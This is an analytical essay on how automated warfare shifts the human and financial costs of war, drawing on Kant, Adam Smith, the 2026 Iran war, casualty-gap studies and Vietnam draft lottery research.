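# Who bears the costs of war when fighting is automated

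## Who pays for a war, and what automation changes

The people who decide to fight a war rarely bear most of its harms and expenses themselves. Soldiers and civilians die or suffer injuries. Survivors may suffer psychological harm for decades, and so may people who killed from a distance and were never in danger. Where a state can conscript, people of military age and their relatives live with draft exposure, the risk of a call-up, even if none comes. Bombing destroys homes and empties towns. Taxpayers fund the fighting, or their government borrows and later taxpayers repay the debt. A war that interrupts trade also raises prices for people far away.

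Automated fighting, which includes armed drones, software that proposes targets, and weapons that attack without further orders, is becoming more common. It can keep a country's own soldiers away from the enemy, but it does not reduce the danger equally for everyone. An air force that sends a drone instead of a crewed jet protects its pilot, while the people being bombed are in as much danger as before. Voters in the attacking country feel the pilot's safety far more than the danger to those people, so automation may change the politics of war as well as how it is fought.

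### The costs and the people who bear them

| Who bears the cost | Main costs | Can they vote in the country that chose the war? |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers sent to fight | Death, injury, psychological harm | Mostly yes |
| Their families and home communities | Bereavement, care of the wounded, lost earnings | Mostly yes |
| People exposed to a draft | Risk of conscription, interrupted work and study | Mostly yes |
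| Remote operators, who steer, supervise or approve attacks by machines from outside the place attacked | Psychological harm, little physical danger | Mostly yes |
| Taxpayers and consumers | Taxes, public debt, higher prices | Mostly yes, but not the future taxpayers who inherit the debt |
| Soldiers and civilians of the country attacked | Death, injury, psychological harm, conscription, destroyed homes | No |
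| People in third countries | Retaliatory strikes, displacement, higher prices | No |

Not everyone who fights for a country can vote there. Non-citizens serve in the US armed forces, and until 1971 the United States could draft men at 18 while most states did not let them vote until 21. The burden is also uneven among groups that can vote. Researchers call the difference in war deaths between richer and poorer communities in the same country the casualty gap.

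The widest divide, though, is between people with a vote and people without one, as the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026 shows. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, lists 18 American service members killed and 824 wounded by 15 September. For Iran it lists 3,636 dead by 7 April alone, 1,701 of them civilians. The World Health Organization counts 3,375, according to Al-Shalchi (2026), in *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched*. On either figure, Iranian deaths outnumber American ones by about two hundred to one. The war also harmed people in countries that had not chosen it. Israel's operations in southern Lebanon, which followed attacks by the armed group Hezbollah, reportedly displaced more than a million people, about a fifth of Lebanon's population, and some 360,000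 had still not gone home in August. Iran also fired on the Gulf states, whose residents had no say in the decisions of either Iran or the United States.

### Kant and Smith on who feels a war

The best-known argument that such costs restrain governments comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant. In his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*, Kant proposed that every state should have a republican constitution, meaning that citizens have representatives and the executive does not make the laws. His argument relies more on citizens' prudence than on their virtue. If a government needs its citizens' consent to go to war, they will hesitate, because they would have to fight, pay for the war themselves, repair the devastation, and carry a debt that would sour the peace that followed. Kant argued that a ruler who treats the state as private property can start a war for trivial reasons, because the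 ruler gives up no banquets, hunts or palaces.

This argument assumes that the people who consent to a war also bear its burdens, that they foresee those burdens, and that their refusal binds the government. The first assumption is the weakest for a powerful state that fights abroad, because the devastation happens in another country and a volunteer army spares most citizens the fighting. Of the burdens Kant lists, that leaves most citizens only the financial ones. Because the restraint comes from citizens' fear for themselves, it doesn't protect foreigners once that fear is gone.

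Kant's second objection to war as rulers waged it concerned soldiers. Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism* quotes his complaint that to hire men to kill or be killed is to use them as "mere machines and instruments". The same essay quotes his demand that citizens consent, through their representatives, to each declaration of war and not merely to war in general. Replacing hired soldiers with machines removes the wrong Kant saw in hiring them, but it also removes one of the costs that were supposed to make citizens careful about giving that consent.

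In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), the Scottish economist Adam Smith described a public that felt almost none of the burden of war. In a passage reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith observes that the true costs of war remain hidden*, he wrote that people in the capital of a great empire, and in provinces far from the fighting, "enjoy, at their ease, the amusement of reading in the newspapers" about their fleets and armies. Their taxes rose only slightly because the government borrowed the rest of the money, and the amusement made up for the increase. Many were sorry when peace came, since it ended both the entertainment and their hopes of conquest and glory. Later in the same chapter, Smith argued that if governments paid for wars with taxes raised within the year, wars would end sooner and states would start them less lightly.

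Kant counted debt among the evils that would make citizens hesitate to go to war, whereas Smith thought governments used borrowing to keep citizens from noticing how much a war cost. Kant also imagined a public that would fight and pay, while Smith imagined one of spectators. A country whose machines do the dangerous work looks more like Smith's empire than Kant's republic, though it would take evidence to show how much more.

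The costs of war may shape public opinion less than Kant supposed. People also support wars out of fear, anger, loyalty or a belief that the cause is just, and they may accept heavy losses. Nor is restraint always good. A public that shrinks from every casualty may refuse to stop a massacre abroad, and a way of fighting that risks fewer soldiers would then remove an obstacle to a war worth fighting. These points affect whether losing restraint would be regrettable in a given case, but they give no reason to think that restraint would survive once the costs were gone.

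### From burden to decision

The old argument amounts to a chain with four stages:

burden → opinion → representatives → decision

Citizens bear part of a war's cost, and those who bear it, or watch their neighbours bear it, turn against the war. Their representatives respond by refusing, limiting or ending the war, perhaps because they fear losing their seats. When this process works, it supports democratic accountability, meaning the ability of voters and their representatives to learn of, judge, limit and punish a government's use of force.

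Each step in this chain can fail on its own. The burden may fall on foreigners, or on a few towns that most voters never visit. Voters may turn against a war without changing their votes, because they vote on other issues. A president may continue a war over the legislature's objections. Automation acts most directly at the start of the chain, by reducing the deaths that voters hear about. The size of that effect depends on casualty sensitivity, which is how far support for a war falls as a country's own soldiers die. Automation can also affect later steps. A drone strike that puts no soldier at risk may get little news coverage, and a law written to limit the sending of troops may be hard to apply when none are sent.

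Financial costs may keep some public pressure on a government even when deaths do not. The Congressional Research Service observed that, with relatively few American casualties in the Iran war, much public attention in the United States had gone to the resources the military was using up. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of US operations at $38 billion by 1 August. Iran's attacks on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil and gas, affected households more directly. Brent crude, the international benchmark, cost $72.48 a barrel the day before the war and $118.35 on 31 March, and was back at $112 on 22 October, according to CBS News' *Iran War Updates*. Higher fuel prices gave even drivers who knew nobody in the military a reason to dislike the war. But fuel prices are a less clear signal than deaths, because they rise and fall for many reasons and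 a government can blame the enemy for them.

### Three kinds of automated fighting

The type of machine determines how much of the burden automation removes, and from whom. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) classifies military uses of AI by whether the system takes a direct part in killing and how much of the decision people hand over to it. The second criterion separates three kinds of weapon or tool that news reports often treat as one. Armies rarely publish how many attacks involve each kind, so any ranking by use is rough.

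A remotely piloted weapon is a drone or other machine that a person steers and fires from a distance. A crew on the ground flies the American MQ-9 Reaper, for example, over a data link, watches through its cameras and releases its missiles. This is the most familiar and probably the most common kind in 2026. Both armies in Ukraine fly small armed drones in very large numbers, and the United States lost about a quarter of its Reaper fleet through heavy use over and around Iran, according to an August press report that the Congressional Research Service cites. Those losses cost money but killed no crew members. Remotely piloted weapons still need people to operate them, but they move those people out of danger.

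An AI targeting tool is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. The leading current example is the American air strikes on Iran in 2026. Jungherr and colleagues note reports that the strikes relied on AI-enabled target selection, which let the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time. The use of such software is harder to count than the use of drones, because a bomb aimed with its help looks like any other, and the public evidence comes mostly from the press. The software speeds up attacks, which first affects people living near the targets. It does not by itself take soldiers out of danger, since a pilot may still have to fly to the target. Human review may also become less thorough. Jungherr and colleagues argue that, for real control, the person approving an attack must understand what the system is doing, be able to step in, and answer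 for the result. Someone approving a long list of targets under time pressure may meet none of these conditions.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The nearest current example is in Ukraine, where Jungherr and colleagues describe autonomous drones and ground robots as an important feature of the war and a source of tactical advantage. But "autonomous" can also describe drones that lock on to a target a pilot has chosen and fly the last stretch alone, so that jamming the radio link does not stop them. These drones do not meet the strict definition, because a person picked the target. Weapons that do meet it remain the rarest of the three types, and Jungherr and colleagues call fully autonomous lethal systems an edge case among military uses of AI. Yet they could change the distribution of costs most, because they reduce the need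 for operators as well as the danger to soldiers.

Many long-range attack drones belong to none of these groups. Most of the drones that Iran launched at Israel and the Gulf states fly to coordinates set before take-off, which makes them closer to slow, cheap cruise missiles. Readers therefore can't tell much from a headline about a drone strike about how many of the decisions were automated.

### The war on Iran in 2026

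The war began on 28 February, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran answered with missiles and drones across the region. Heavy bombing lasted until a ceasefire on 7 April. After talks failed, the United States began a blockade of Iranian ports on 13 April. On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war, but Iran attacked merchant ships, and the United States bombed Iran again on 26 June and much more heavily from 7 July. President Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. The two sides traded attacks until 23 July and again in early September. The Institute for the Study of War's weekly digests for October and November, in Babel Street's *Iran Conflict Updates* (2026), describe Iranian attacks on shipping, stalled indirect talks and, by November, limited American strikes on Qeshm Island in the Strait of Hormuz. On 1 December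 Trump said that the United States no longer needed an agreement, as Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026) reported, while Iranian officials said they had plans to force an end to the blockade. On 3 December the blockade was still in place and had turned away 163 commercial vessels, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*, and Iran was claiming that its mines had struck more tankers. Full-scale bombing had not resumed, but the two sides had not made peace.

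The United States fought the war largely with crewed aircraft and missiles, using AI tools to speed up the choice of targets. The Congressional Research Service reports that the war had cost $33.4 billion by 29 June, including $22.3 billion for munitions. One think tank estimates that by April the United States had used about a third of its stock of Tomahawk cruise missiles. Pilots still flew over Iran, and on 3 April Iranian forces shot down an F-15E fighter with two people aboard. *Timeline* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, records that the United States lost more aircraft during the search before rescuers recovered both.

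Two Iranian strikes on forces stationed outside Iran caused half of the 18 American deaths. One killed six Army reservists at a command post in Kuwait on 1 March, and the other killed three troops in Jordan on 17 July. Distance and missiles did more to keep American losses low than weapons that choose their own targets. The war is therefore good evidence of how a democracy behaves when few of its soldiers die, but much weaker evidence about autonomous weapons.

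## Which citizens die: income, place and military service

Too few Americans have died in the Iran war to show which parts of the United States lose the most people when the country fights. Enough died in earlier wars, and the fullest study of those deaths is *The Casualty Gap* (2010), by the political scientist Douglas Kriner and the law professor Francis Shen. They set out in 2004 to learn whether poorer Americans die in war more often than richer ones. The Pentagon records the home towns of soldiers who die but does not publish their individual income or schooling, so Kriner and Shen matched the home towns of more than 400,000 service members who died in the Second World War, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq to census figures on income and education.

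### The size of the gap

Kriner and Shen ranked communities by income and divided them into tenths. If deaths fell evenly, the poorest three tenths and the richest three tenths would each suffer 30% of them. *America's Casualty Gap* (2010), an article drawn from their book, gives the actual shares for three wars. Their *Invisible Inequality* (2016) compares median family income, in year-2000 dollars, between the quarter of communities with the highest death rates and the rest.

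| War | Deaths from the poorest three tenths | Deaths from the richest three tenths | How much poorer the high-death communities were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 35% | 25% | $5,500 |
| Vietnam | 36% | 26% | $8,200 |
| Iraq | 38% | 23% | More than $11,000 (Iraq and Afghanistan) |

In the Korean and Vietnam wars, the poorest three tenths of places suffered about 1.4 deaths for every death in the richest three tenths. In the Iraq war, they suffered about 1.65. The middle four tenths suffered close to an even share in all three wars. Catherine Lutz's *US and Coalition Casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan* (2011) counts 4,457 American military deaths in Iraq by June 2011. If 38% of those came from the poorest three tenths, these places lost about 360 more people than they would have under an even split.

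The dollar figures show the gap doubling between Korea and Iraq, which probably overstates the change. Kriner and Shen compared counties for Korea and Vietnam. For Iraq and Afghanistan they used census places, which are much smaller, and compared the 700 with the highest death rates with those that had lost nobody. One death was enough to put a town with fewer than about 1,070 male residents in the high group, while a city that had lost dozens of people could fall into neither group. The $11,000 gap is therefore mostly between small places. The shares of deaths are a safer guide to the trend, and they show little change from Korea to Vietnam and a moderate widening in Iraq.

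The Second World War, by contrast, had "almost no casualty gap", according to *America's uneven war toll*, the University of Minnesota's summary of the 2016 paper. *Unequal Sacrifice*, The Nation's review of the 2010 book, reports that the poorest and least educated counties even had lower death rates than average. The draft reached nearly every kind of family, and the armed forces rejected men who failed their health and literacy standards, many of whom came from the poorest places.

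Injuries follow a similar pattern to deaths. In Iraq and Afghanistan, more than seven Americans were wounded for each one who died. Kriner and Shen used a freedom-of-information request to get the number of wounded from each county. The poorest three tenths of communities had 4,573 wounded and the richest three tenths had 2,995, though the very poorest tenth had fewer than the tenths just above it. The Pentagon declined to define "wounded", calling it a medical judgment, so outsiders cannot tell how serious an injury had to be to be counted.

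Americans are divided over whether this inequality exists. In a 2011 poll for the same research, 45% of respondents thought the dead came equally from richer and poorer places, and about as many knew they did not.

### Who joins, and who gets the dangerous jobs

A poor town can lose more people because more of its residents join the military, or because those who join get more dangerous work. Kriner and Shen call unequal joining "selection" and unequal assignment "sorting", and they think both contributed.

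The way the United States raised its armies affected who served. The wars in Korea and Vietnam required far fewer men than the Second World War, so the government deferred many of those it could have drafted, and better-off families were good at obtaining deferments. The draft ended in 1973, and the military pay and college benefits offered to volunteers are worth most to people with few alternatives. In 1964 more than 17% of the men the Army drafted had some college education. By 1977 only 5% of new Army recruits did, although nearly 30% of men of military age had been to college. A 1994 RAND study found that youth unemployment and the growth of military pay relative to civilian pay were among the strongest influences on how many well-qualified recruits the Army could attract.

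The services sort people after they join, using test scores to decide which jobs to offer them. Colonel Samuel Hays wrote in 1967 that assignment could matter more than the draft, since there was little equity between "pounding a typewriter in the Pentagon" and carrying a rifle in Vietnam. Kriner and Shen found that poverty in soldiers' home communities was more strongly related to death rates among infantry and enlisted soldiers than among officers and soldiers in other branches. Sorting would produce this pattern, because officers need a degree and infantry soldiers do not.

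The Army also sorted recruits in the Second World War. Until the autumn of 1944, it sent most of its "high-quality" recruits to the air forces and the supply and service branches, according to an abstract of John S. Reed's work on riflemen published by the Society for Military History. This should have left the riskiest ground fighting to men with less schooling, yet Kriner and Shen found almost no casualty gap between communities. The draft seems to have offset the sorting by reaching widely and turning away many of the poorest men.

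### What changes when machines take the dangerous jobs

If the gap in deaths comes from selection (who enters the military), machines reduce the number of deaths but the same groups remain over-represented, because the remaining soldiers still come from the same places. If it comes from sorting (which jobs soldiers are given), the result depends on which jobs are automated. Armies have so far automated some of the work of pilots before that of infantry soldiers, and pilots are usually officers with degrees.

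Suppose an army of 10,000 has 6,000 soldiers from the poorer half of the country's communities and 4,000 from the richer half. The poorer group has 3,000 soldiers in front-line jobs, and the richer group has 1,000, including 500 pilots. A front-line soldier has a 2% chance of dying, and everyone else in the army has a 0.2% chance. When a machine takes over a soldier's job, that soldier moves to safer work.

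| Situation | Deaths, poorer half | Deaths, richer half | Total | Poorer half's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 66 | 26 | 92 | 72% |
| Machines replace the 500 pilots | 66 | 17 | 83 | 80% |
| Machines replace all front-line soldiers | 12 | 8 | 20 | 60% |
| The same, and both halves supply equal numbers of recruits | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |

Replacing the pilots lowers total deaths but widens the gap. Replacing everyone at the front removes the effect of sorting, so the poorer half's share of deaths falls to its share of the soldiers. Only a change in recruitment closes the gap completely. Even where the gap in shares stays large, poorer communities can have very few extra deaths. They have 4 in the third row, compared with 40 in the first.

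Automation may also change who joins the military. Economists have two rival accounts of how: "deskilling", in which easy-to-use weapons let an army recruit less qualified people, and "skill-biased technological change", in which complicated equipment makes an army more selective. Asoni, Gilli and colleagues (2021), in *Skill-biased technological change and the demographic composition of the US military, 1979-2008*, found support for the second account. They used two national surveys that followed teenagers into adulthood, one starting in 1979 and the other in 1997. In the earlier group, people in the middle three fifths of test scores were about equally likely to join. In the later group, people in the second-highest fifth were significantly more likely to join than the others. If this continues, fewer poor Americans will die in military service, but fewer will get the pay and training that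 attract them to the military.

### Are the people who die poor?

A gap between communities does not necessarily mean a gap between individuals, because the son of a prosperous farmer in a poor county counts as a death from a poor community. Kriner and Shen acknowledge that they cannot settle the matter with their data, although their further analyses also pointed to a gap between individuals.

The surveys that Asoni and colleagues used avoid this problem because they record each family's own income, and they show a different pattern of enlistment. In the 1979 group, people from families earning between $17,000 and $27,000 in 2017 dollars were the most likely to enlist. In the 1997 group, enlistment was most likely at family incomes between $69,000 and $107,000, and people from the poorest and richest families were less likely to join than those in the middle. The result held when the researchers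 looked only at the Army and Marines, and when they left out officers.

Entry rules partly explain why few recruits come from the poorest backgrounds. Pentagon policy bars anyone who scores below the 10th percentile on the entrance test. People between the 10th and 30th percentiles may make up no more than 4% of a year's recruits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), though the defence secretary can raise the limit to 20% by notifying Congress. Poor schools and poor health therefore keep many of the poorest young people out of the military and its wars.

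The most direct challenge to Kriner and Shen comes from *Who Will Fight* (Carter, Smith and Wojtaszek, 2016), which used the Army's own records on more than 500,000 men who enlisted between 2000 and 2010. Among men with similar test scores, those from the poorest tenth of neighbourhoods were 7 percentage points less likely than those from the richest tenth to choose a combat job. They were also 1.6 points less likely to deploy within five years, and half a point less likely to be injured by enemy action, which happened to about 3% of all the men. The difference in injuries disappeared among men in the same jobs with similar lengths of service, so poorer recruits were a little safer mainly because of the jobs they held. Carter and colleagues think many of them joined for steady work, while better-off men who enlisted during a war were more likely to want to fight.

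The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Carter and colleagues measured the risk to each soldier, while Kriner and Shen counted deaths in relation to the income of whole communities. A neighbourhood that sends 15 recruits for every 10 from a richer one will suffer more injuries even if each of its recruits is slightly safer. Carter and colleagues also left out officers, the Marines, the reserves and everyone who enlisted before 2000. They measured income by neighbourhood, so their study, like Kriner and Shen's, can't show which individuals were poor.

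But some of the disagreement between the studies is real. Kriner and Shen found that the gap in deaths between richer and poorer communities was widest in the Iraq war. If recruits were by then coming from better-off families, as Asoni and colleagues found, the military's sorting of recruits into dangerous jobs would have had to become much more unequal for the gap to widen, and the Army's records suggest the opposite. The evidence that richer communities suffer less than their share of deaths is stronger than the evidence that the gap has grown steadily, and there is little support for the idea that the very poorest Americans do most of the fighting.

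If Kriner and Shen are right about sorting, machines that replace infantry soldiers will narrow the gap. If Carter and colleagues are right that combat jobs attract somewhat more of the better-off recruits, removing those jobs could leave poorer communities with a larger share of a much smaller number of deaths.

### Recent recruits and recent deaths

Since those studies, the mix of recruits has shifted slightly towards poorer neighbourhoods. The poorest fifth of neighbourhoods supplied 17.4% of new recruits to all the services in fiscal 2012, according to *Non-Prior Service (NPS) and Prior Service (PS) Active Component Enlisted Accessions, FY12*, a table that the research organisation CNA prepared for the Pentagon. The FY19 edition puts the share at 19.7%. The Army, which does much of the ground fighting, drew more heavily on poorer places. Over the same period, the poorest fifth's share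 of its recruits rose from 19.9% to 22.9%, while the combined share of the richest two fifths fell from about 37% to 34%. These shares differ only modestly from an even split, in which each fifth would supply 20%.

The Army missed its fiscal 2022 recruiting goal of 60,000 by about 15,000, according to the Office of People Analytics' *Population Representation in the Military Services* (2025), the Pentagon's official survey of who serves. That year the Army and the Navy each took almost 4% of their recruits from people who scored between the 10th and 30th percentiles on the entrance test, close to the legal limit. When volunteers are scarce, the services look for more people with scores near the bottom of the permitted range.

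Military recruitment in the United States now differs more clearly by region than by income. The Office of People Analytics divides each state's share of recruits by its share of people aged 18 to 24, so a state that sends recruits in proportion to its young population scores 1. Hawaii scored 2.17, Florida 1.54, Georgia 1.39 and South Carolina 1.34, while Vermont scored 0.56 and North Dakota 0.50. Several of the lowest-scoring states are rural, which does not fit the common belief that rural areas as a whole send the most soldiers, although a statewide score can hide differences between towns and farms. *The Erosion of Civic Virtue*, a study of Army recruits from 1990 to 2022, also found that the Southeast had become increasingly over-represented, and linked the change to the technology that recruiters use.

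Race follows a different pattern from income. Black Americans were about 20% of new recruits in fiscal 2022 and 15% of the population aged 18 to 24. Black men in Carter and colleagues' data were 26 percentage points less likely than white men to choose a combat job, and they were also less likely to be injured by enemy action. Early in the Vietnam War, Black soldiers died out of proportion to their numbers, and civil-rights leaders protested this in the mid-1960s. The disproportion shrank as the war went on, and Kriner and Shen found no racial casualty gap in the wars they studied.

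An army can treat groups unequally even when there is no gap in their combat deaths. In the First World War, American commanders doubted that Black soldiers could fight well, so they assigned most of them to labour and supply work and kept Black infantry units away from the heaviest fighting. Lopez, in *Not All Soldiers Fight the Same War*, summarises research by Connor Huff, Eric Min and Robert Schub which found that white infantry units suffered far more combat deaths as a result. Black soldiers were more likely to die of disease and accidents, because their units had worse housing, sanitation and medical care.

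Nearly all of this research is about the United States, though Russia's deaths in Ukraine have also fallen heavily on poorer regions. The Iran war adds little evidence on income because the number of deaths is so small. Richardson's *Latest Pentagon casualty report for Middle East operations against Iran* (2026) gives the Pentagon's total for the war and related operations in the region as 21 deaths by 19 October. If those deaths were spread evenly, about 6 would come from the poorest three tenths of communities, and if they were as unequal as in Iraq, 8 would. Chance could easily move either count up or down by two, so even a complete list of home towns could not show whether the deaths were spread evenly or as unequally as in Iraq. A war with very few deaths may be as unequal as earlier ones without anyone being able to measure it.

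The Iran war shows how danger can spread beyond the infantry. The six Army reservists who died in Kuwait were at a command post, and the attack in Jordan hit an air base. *Pentagon identifies two soldiers killed in Jordan* (Richardson, 2026) names two of the dead there, a first lieutenant and a private. A missile that reaches a base behind the lines endangers clerks and officers as well as riflemen. If long-range attacks cause more of the deaths in future wars, soldiers' jobs will protect them less, and the gap will depend more on who joins and whose unit goes abroad.

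### Contractors and partner forces

The Pentagon's count of the war dead covers people in uniform and a small number of its civilian employees, which leaves out most of those who died on the American side after 2001. *U.S. Military, Veterans, Contractors & Allies*, from the Costs of War project at Brown University, puts the American military dead in the post-2001 wars at just over 7,053. It also estimates that 8,189 contractors died, employees of private firms who did work such as driving, cooking and guarding bases for the US military. The largest group is soldiers and police from Afghanistan, Pakistan, Iraq and Syria, of whom more than 178,346 died, about 25 for every American service member killed.

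The figure for contractors is the least certain. Foreigners made up much of the workforce, and Costs of War reports that their deaths often go unrecorded and their families uncompensated. Lutz had to extrapolate from a partial count, in which only 23% of the contractors who died up to April 2007 were US citizens. If that share held for the whole period, about 1,900 of the 8,189 were Americans, and more than 6,000 were foreigners whose relatives had no vote in the United States. Kriner and Shen count only military deaths, so their measure of the casualty gap leaves out even the American contractors.

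Hiring contractors and relying on partner armies are older forms of what scholars call risk transfer, fighting in a way that lowers the danger to one's own soldiers and raises it for someone else. As American troops withdrew, Afghan and Iraqi forces took over much of the ground fighting, and American deaths fell while Afghan and Iraqi deaths continued. A drone can replace a soldier without putting anyone else in the same position, but a drone that supports a partner army's infantry may leave the remaining danger to that army's soldiers.

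The usual totals also exclude suicides. Costs of War estimates that at least four times as many service members and veterans of these wars have died by suicide as died in combat. Kriner and Shen argue that soldiers who return to poorer communities have weaker support and face a greater risk of mental disorders, so the inequality in deaths could continue after the fighting ends.

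## Draft risk and opposition to war

The Americans who died in Iraq had all volunteered to serve, and most other Americans did not have to worry about being sent. A draft makes many more people afraid than are killed, because every family with a son of the right age knows he could be called. If Kant was right that citizens resist wars they may have to fight in, exposure to a draft should turn people against a war whether or not they serve. The best test of this idea comes from the lottery that the United States held in December 1969 to decide who would go to Vietnam.

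### A lottery as an experiment

Simple comparisons of men who faced the draft with men who escaped it cannot show whether draft risk changed their politics, because schooling might explain any difference. In the Vietnam years, educated men were more likely than other men to vote and less likely to serve. Davenport (2014), in *Evidence from the Vietnam War era draft*, notes that studies that did not account for this problem often found no link between having a friend or relative in Vietnam and a person's politics.

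The US draft lottery of 1 December 1969 assigned draft risk by chance. Until then, the government had called the oldest eligible men first. On live television, officials drew 366 blue capsules from a glass container, each holding one possible birth date. The first date drawn was 14 September, so eligible men born on that day received number 1 and would be called first. The government then called numbers in order, and for some time nobody knew how far down the list it would go. Because a man's birthday has nothing to do with his parents' income or politics, men with low numbers and men with high numbers differed, on average, only in their draft risk. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment because chance sorts people into groups, much as a scientist would.

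The draw was not perfectly random, and men born late in the year got more than their share of low numbers. Berinsky and Chatfield (2017), in *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Draft Lottery Numbers*, examined this flaw and still defended using the numbers in political research. The government repeated the lottery every year until 1975, but only the first three lotteries led to call-ups (Green and Hyman-Metzger 2024, supplementary material).

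| Lottery | Men it covered, by year of birth | Highest number called | Share of birth dates called |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1944–1950 | 195 | 53% |
| 1970 | 1951 | 125 | 34% |
| 1971 | 1952 | 95 | 26% |
| 1972 | 1953 | None | 0% |

The president's power to draft men expired on 30 June 1973.

### How a low number changed young men's politics

*Caught in the Draft* (2011), by the political scientists Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker, is the best-known study of the lottery. It used a national survey that interviewed high-school seniors in 1965, four years before the lottery, and again in 1973, which made it possible to compare each man's politics before and after he learned his number. The study concentrated on 260 men who had been bound for college. They were about 22 in December 1969, and many had been relying on student deferments that were about to run out.

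Men with low draft lottery numbers were more opposed to the war in 1973, more liberal in general and more likely to have voted for George McGovern, the anti-war Democrat who ran against President Nixon in 1972. According to a *Wall Street Journal* passage quoted in *Vietnam Draft Lottery Influenced Political Views* (Miller 2011), a man with number 1 had a 37% likelihood of voting for Nixon, and a man with number 366 had a 75% likelihood. These must be estimates from a statistical model, since hardly anyone in such a small sample could have held either number. The true gap may have been considerably smaller or larger than 38 points, but even a considerably smaller gap would be important.

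The lottery number also predicted these men's politics better than the party they had favoured as teenagers. According to Pacific Standard's *For Some Boomers, Political Affiliation A Matter of Chance*, most of the change came from Republicans with low numbers, who left their party unusually often. Men with safe numbers began calling themselves independents at about the same rate as college-bound women, who could not be drafted, so the lottery mainly changed the politics of the men at risk. Erikson and Stoker think that fear made those men reconsider their beliefs, either directly or by driving them to learn more about the war.

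The study found no such effect among men who had not been bound for college. By the time of the lottery, many of them had already served or had a reason not to, so their lottery number told them little about their future. The study is limited in what it can show about the public as a whole, because the people who reacted strongly were young, fairly privileged and newly exposed to a danger from which the old rules had protected them.

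Other studies of students at the time are less consistent. *The Draft Lottery and Attitudes Towards the Vietnam War* (Bergan 2010) used a survey of university students from before and after the first lottery and found that self-interest had a substantial effect on support for the war. Green and Hyman-Metzger summarise Bergan's work together with an earlier study by C. F. Longino of 141 students at the University of Virginia, and they report the opposite pattern, with men who had safer numbers more likely to favour withdrawal, though not by a statistically significant margin. They also list a survey of 493 men at three Illinois universities, in which those at risk were more in favour of a rapid withdrawal, and one at Northwestern University, in which a man's number made no difference to whether he signed an anti-war petition. Some disagreement is to be expected with samples this small. The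 Illinois result and Bergan's own account agree with Erikson and Stoker's, but the student surveys would not establish the effect by themselves.

### Fear of service and service itself

A low number could change a man's politics by frightening him or by putting him in the army, where his experiences might change his views. *The Vietnam Draft Lottery and Whites' Racial Attitudes* (Green and Hyman-Metzger 2024) shows how to separate these effects. Among white men born from 1950 to 1952, who became eligible as the lotteries began, having a number called raised the chance of serving by 17 percentage points. Among those born from 1944 to 1949, it raised the chance by only 2.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, because most of these men had already enlisted or obtained deferments. The high-school class of 1965, which Erikson and Stoker studied, falls almost entirely in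 the older group. These men therefore faced a frightening number that, for most of them, made little difference to whether they served, and Erikson and Stoker found that military service did not explain the change in their politics. Miller's husband drew number 16, which changed nothing because he was already a second lieutenant waiting for active duty.

Service had effects of its own. Green and Hyman-Metzger found that white men born from 1950 to 1952 whose draft numbers were called went on to express less hostility towards Black people, which they attributed to serving alongside Black soldiers. The average shift across 20 survey questions was 0.07 standard deviations. Only about one man in six served because of his number, so if the whole effect came from service, it must have been about six times as large for those men, or 0.43 standard deviations. Men in the older group and men born in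 1953, whose numbers hardly affected whether they served, showed no such shift, as one would expect if the cause was life in the army and not the fear of being sent there. But the result is not statistically significant after a strict correction for the many outcomes the study tested.

A person who fears the draft can oppose the war, but can also look for a private way out of it. Kuziemko argues in *"Dodging Up" to College or "Dodging Down" to Jail* that better-off men could avoid the draft by staying in education, while poorer men could do so by making themselves look unfit to serve. Six months after the 1969 lottery, Black men and poorer men with high-risk numbers reported more delinquent behaviour. Other men volunteered before the army could call them, which often gave them some choice over what they did. Angrist (1990) found in *The Draft Lottery and Voluntary Enlistment in the Vietnam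 Era* that men with high-risk numbers were over-represented among volunteers.

### Parents at the polls

Draft risk also affects men's families, including parents, who are older than their sons and more likely to vote. Davenport used birth records and voter checklists from 167 small New Hampshire towns to check whether the parents of men born from 1950 to 1952 voted in the 1972 presidential election. Among registered voters, parents with a son whose draft lottery number put him at risk were more than 4 percentage points more likely to vote than parents whose sons were safe. In a later account for the Midwest Political Science Association, Davenport puts the difference at 2.5 to 4.5 points.

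Most of the effect came from towns that had lost someone in Vietnam before the first lottery. In those towns, turnout was 7 to 9 percentage points higher among parents of men at risk than among parents of men with safe numbers. In towns without a death, the difference was 2 points and not statistically significant. Davenport found little evidence that men in the bereaved towns got fewer deferments, which would have made a low number more dangerous there. A death nearby may have made the danger to one's own son easier to imagine. The study measured turnout, so it cannot show whom these parents voted for.

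Opponents of the Vietnam draft did not defeat President Nixon, who was running the war and won 49 of the 50 states in 1972. By then the government was calling fewer men each year, and the draft ended before the war did. A government that meets resistance from people who could be drafted can draft fewer of them and keep fighting with others, so opposition to the draft does not necessarily stop a war.

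### How long the effect lasted

The people in Erikson and Stoker's survey were questioned again in 1982 and 1997. Men with low draft numbers were still more likely to think the war had been a mistake, as Good Authority, a political science site, noted when the research was a working paper. Most Republicans who had left the party had not returned. But Green and Hyman-Metzger quote Erikson and Stoker's finding that the effect on votes had disappeared by 1980, and the general liberalism of men with low numbers also moved back towards that of men with safe numbers.

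Later research with more data has found less evidence that the draft had lasting political effects. For *Are There Long-Term Effects of the Vietnam Draft on Political Attitudes* (2018), Green, Davenport and Hanson conducted surveys between 2014 and 2016 of men from the three lotteries and found no appreciable effect on a wide range of political attitudes. They also matched birth dates to a large database of registered voters, where men with low lottery numbers voted as often as other men and registered with the same parties. Green and Hyman-Metzger's data, from surveys between 1978 and 2021, likewise show no detectable shift in white men's party, ideology or choice of candidate. A study by John Henderson found signs that high draft risk made men more conservative and less politically active.

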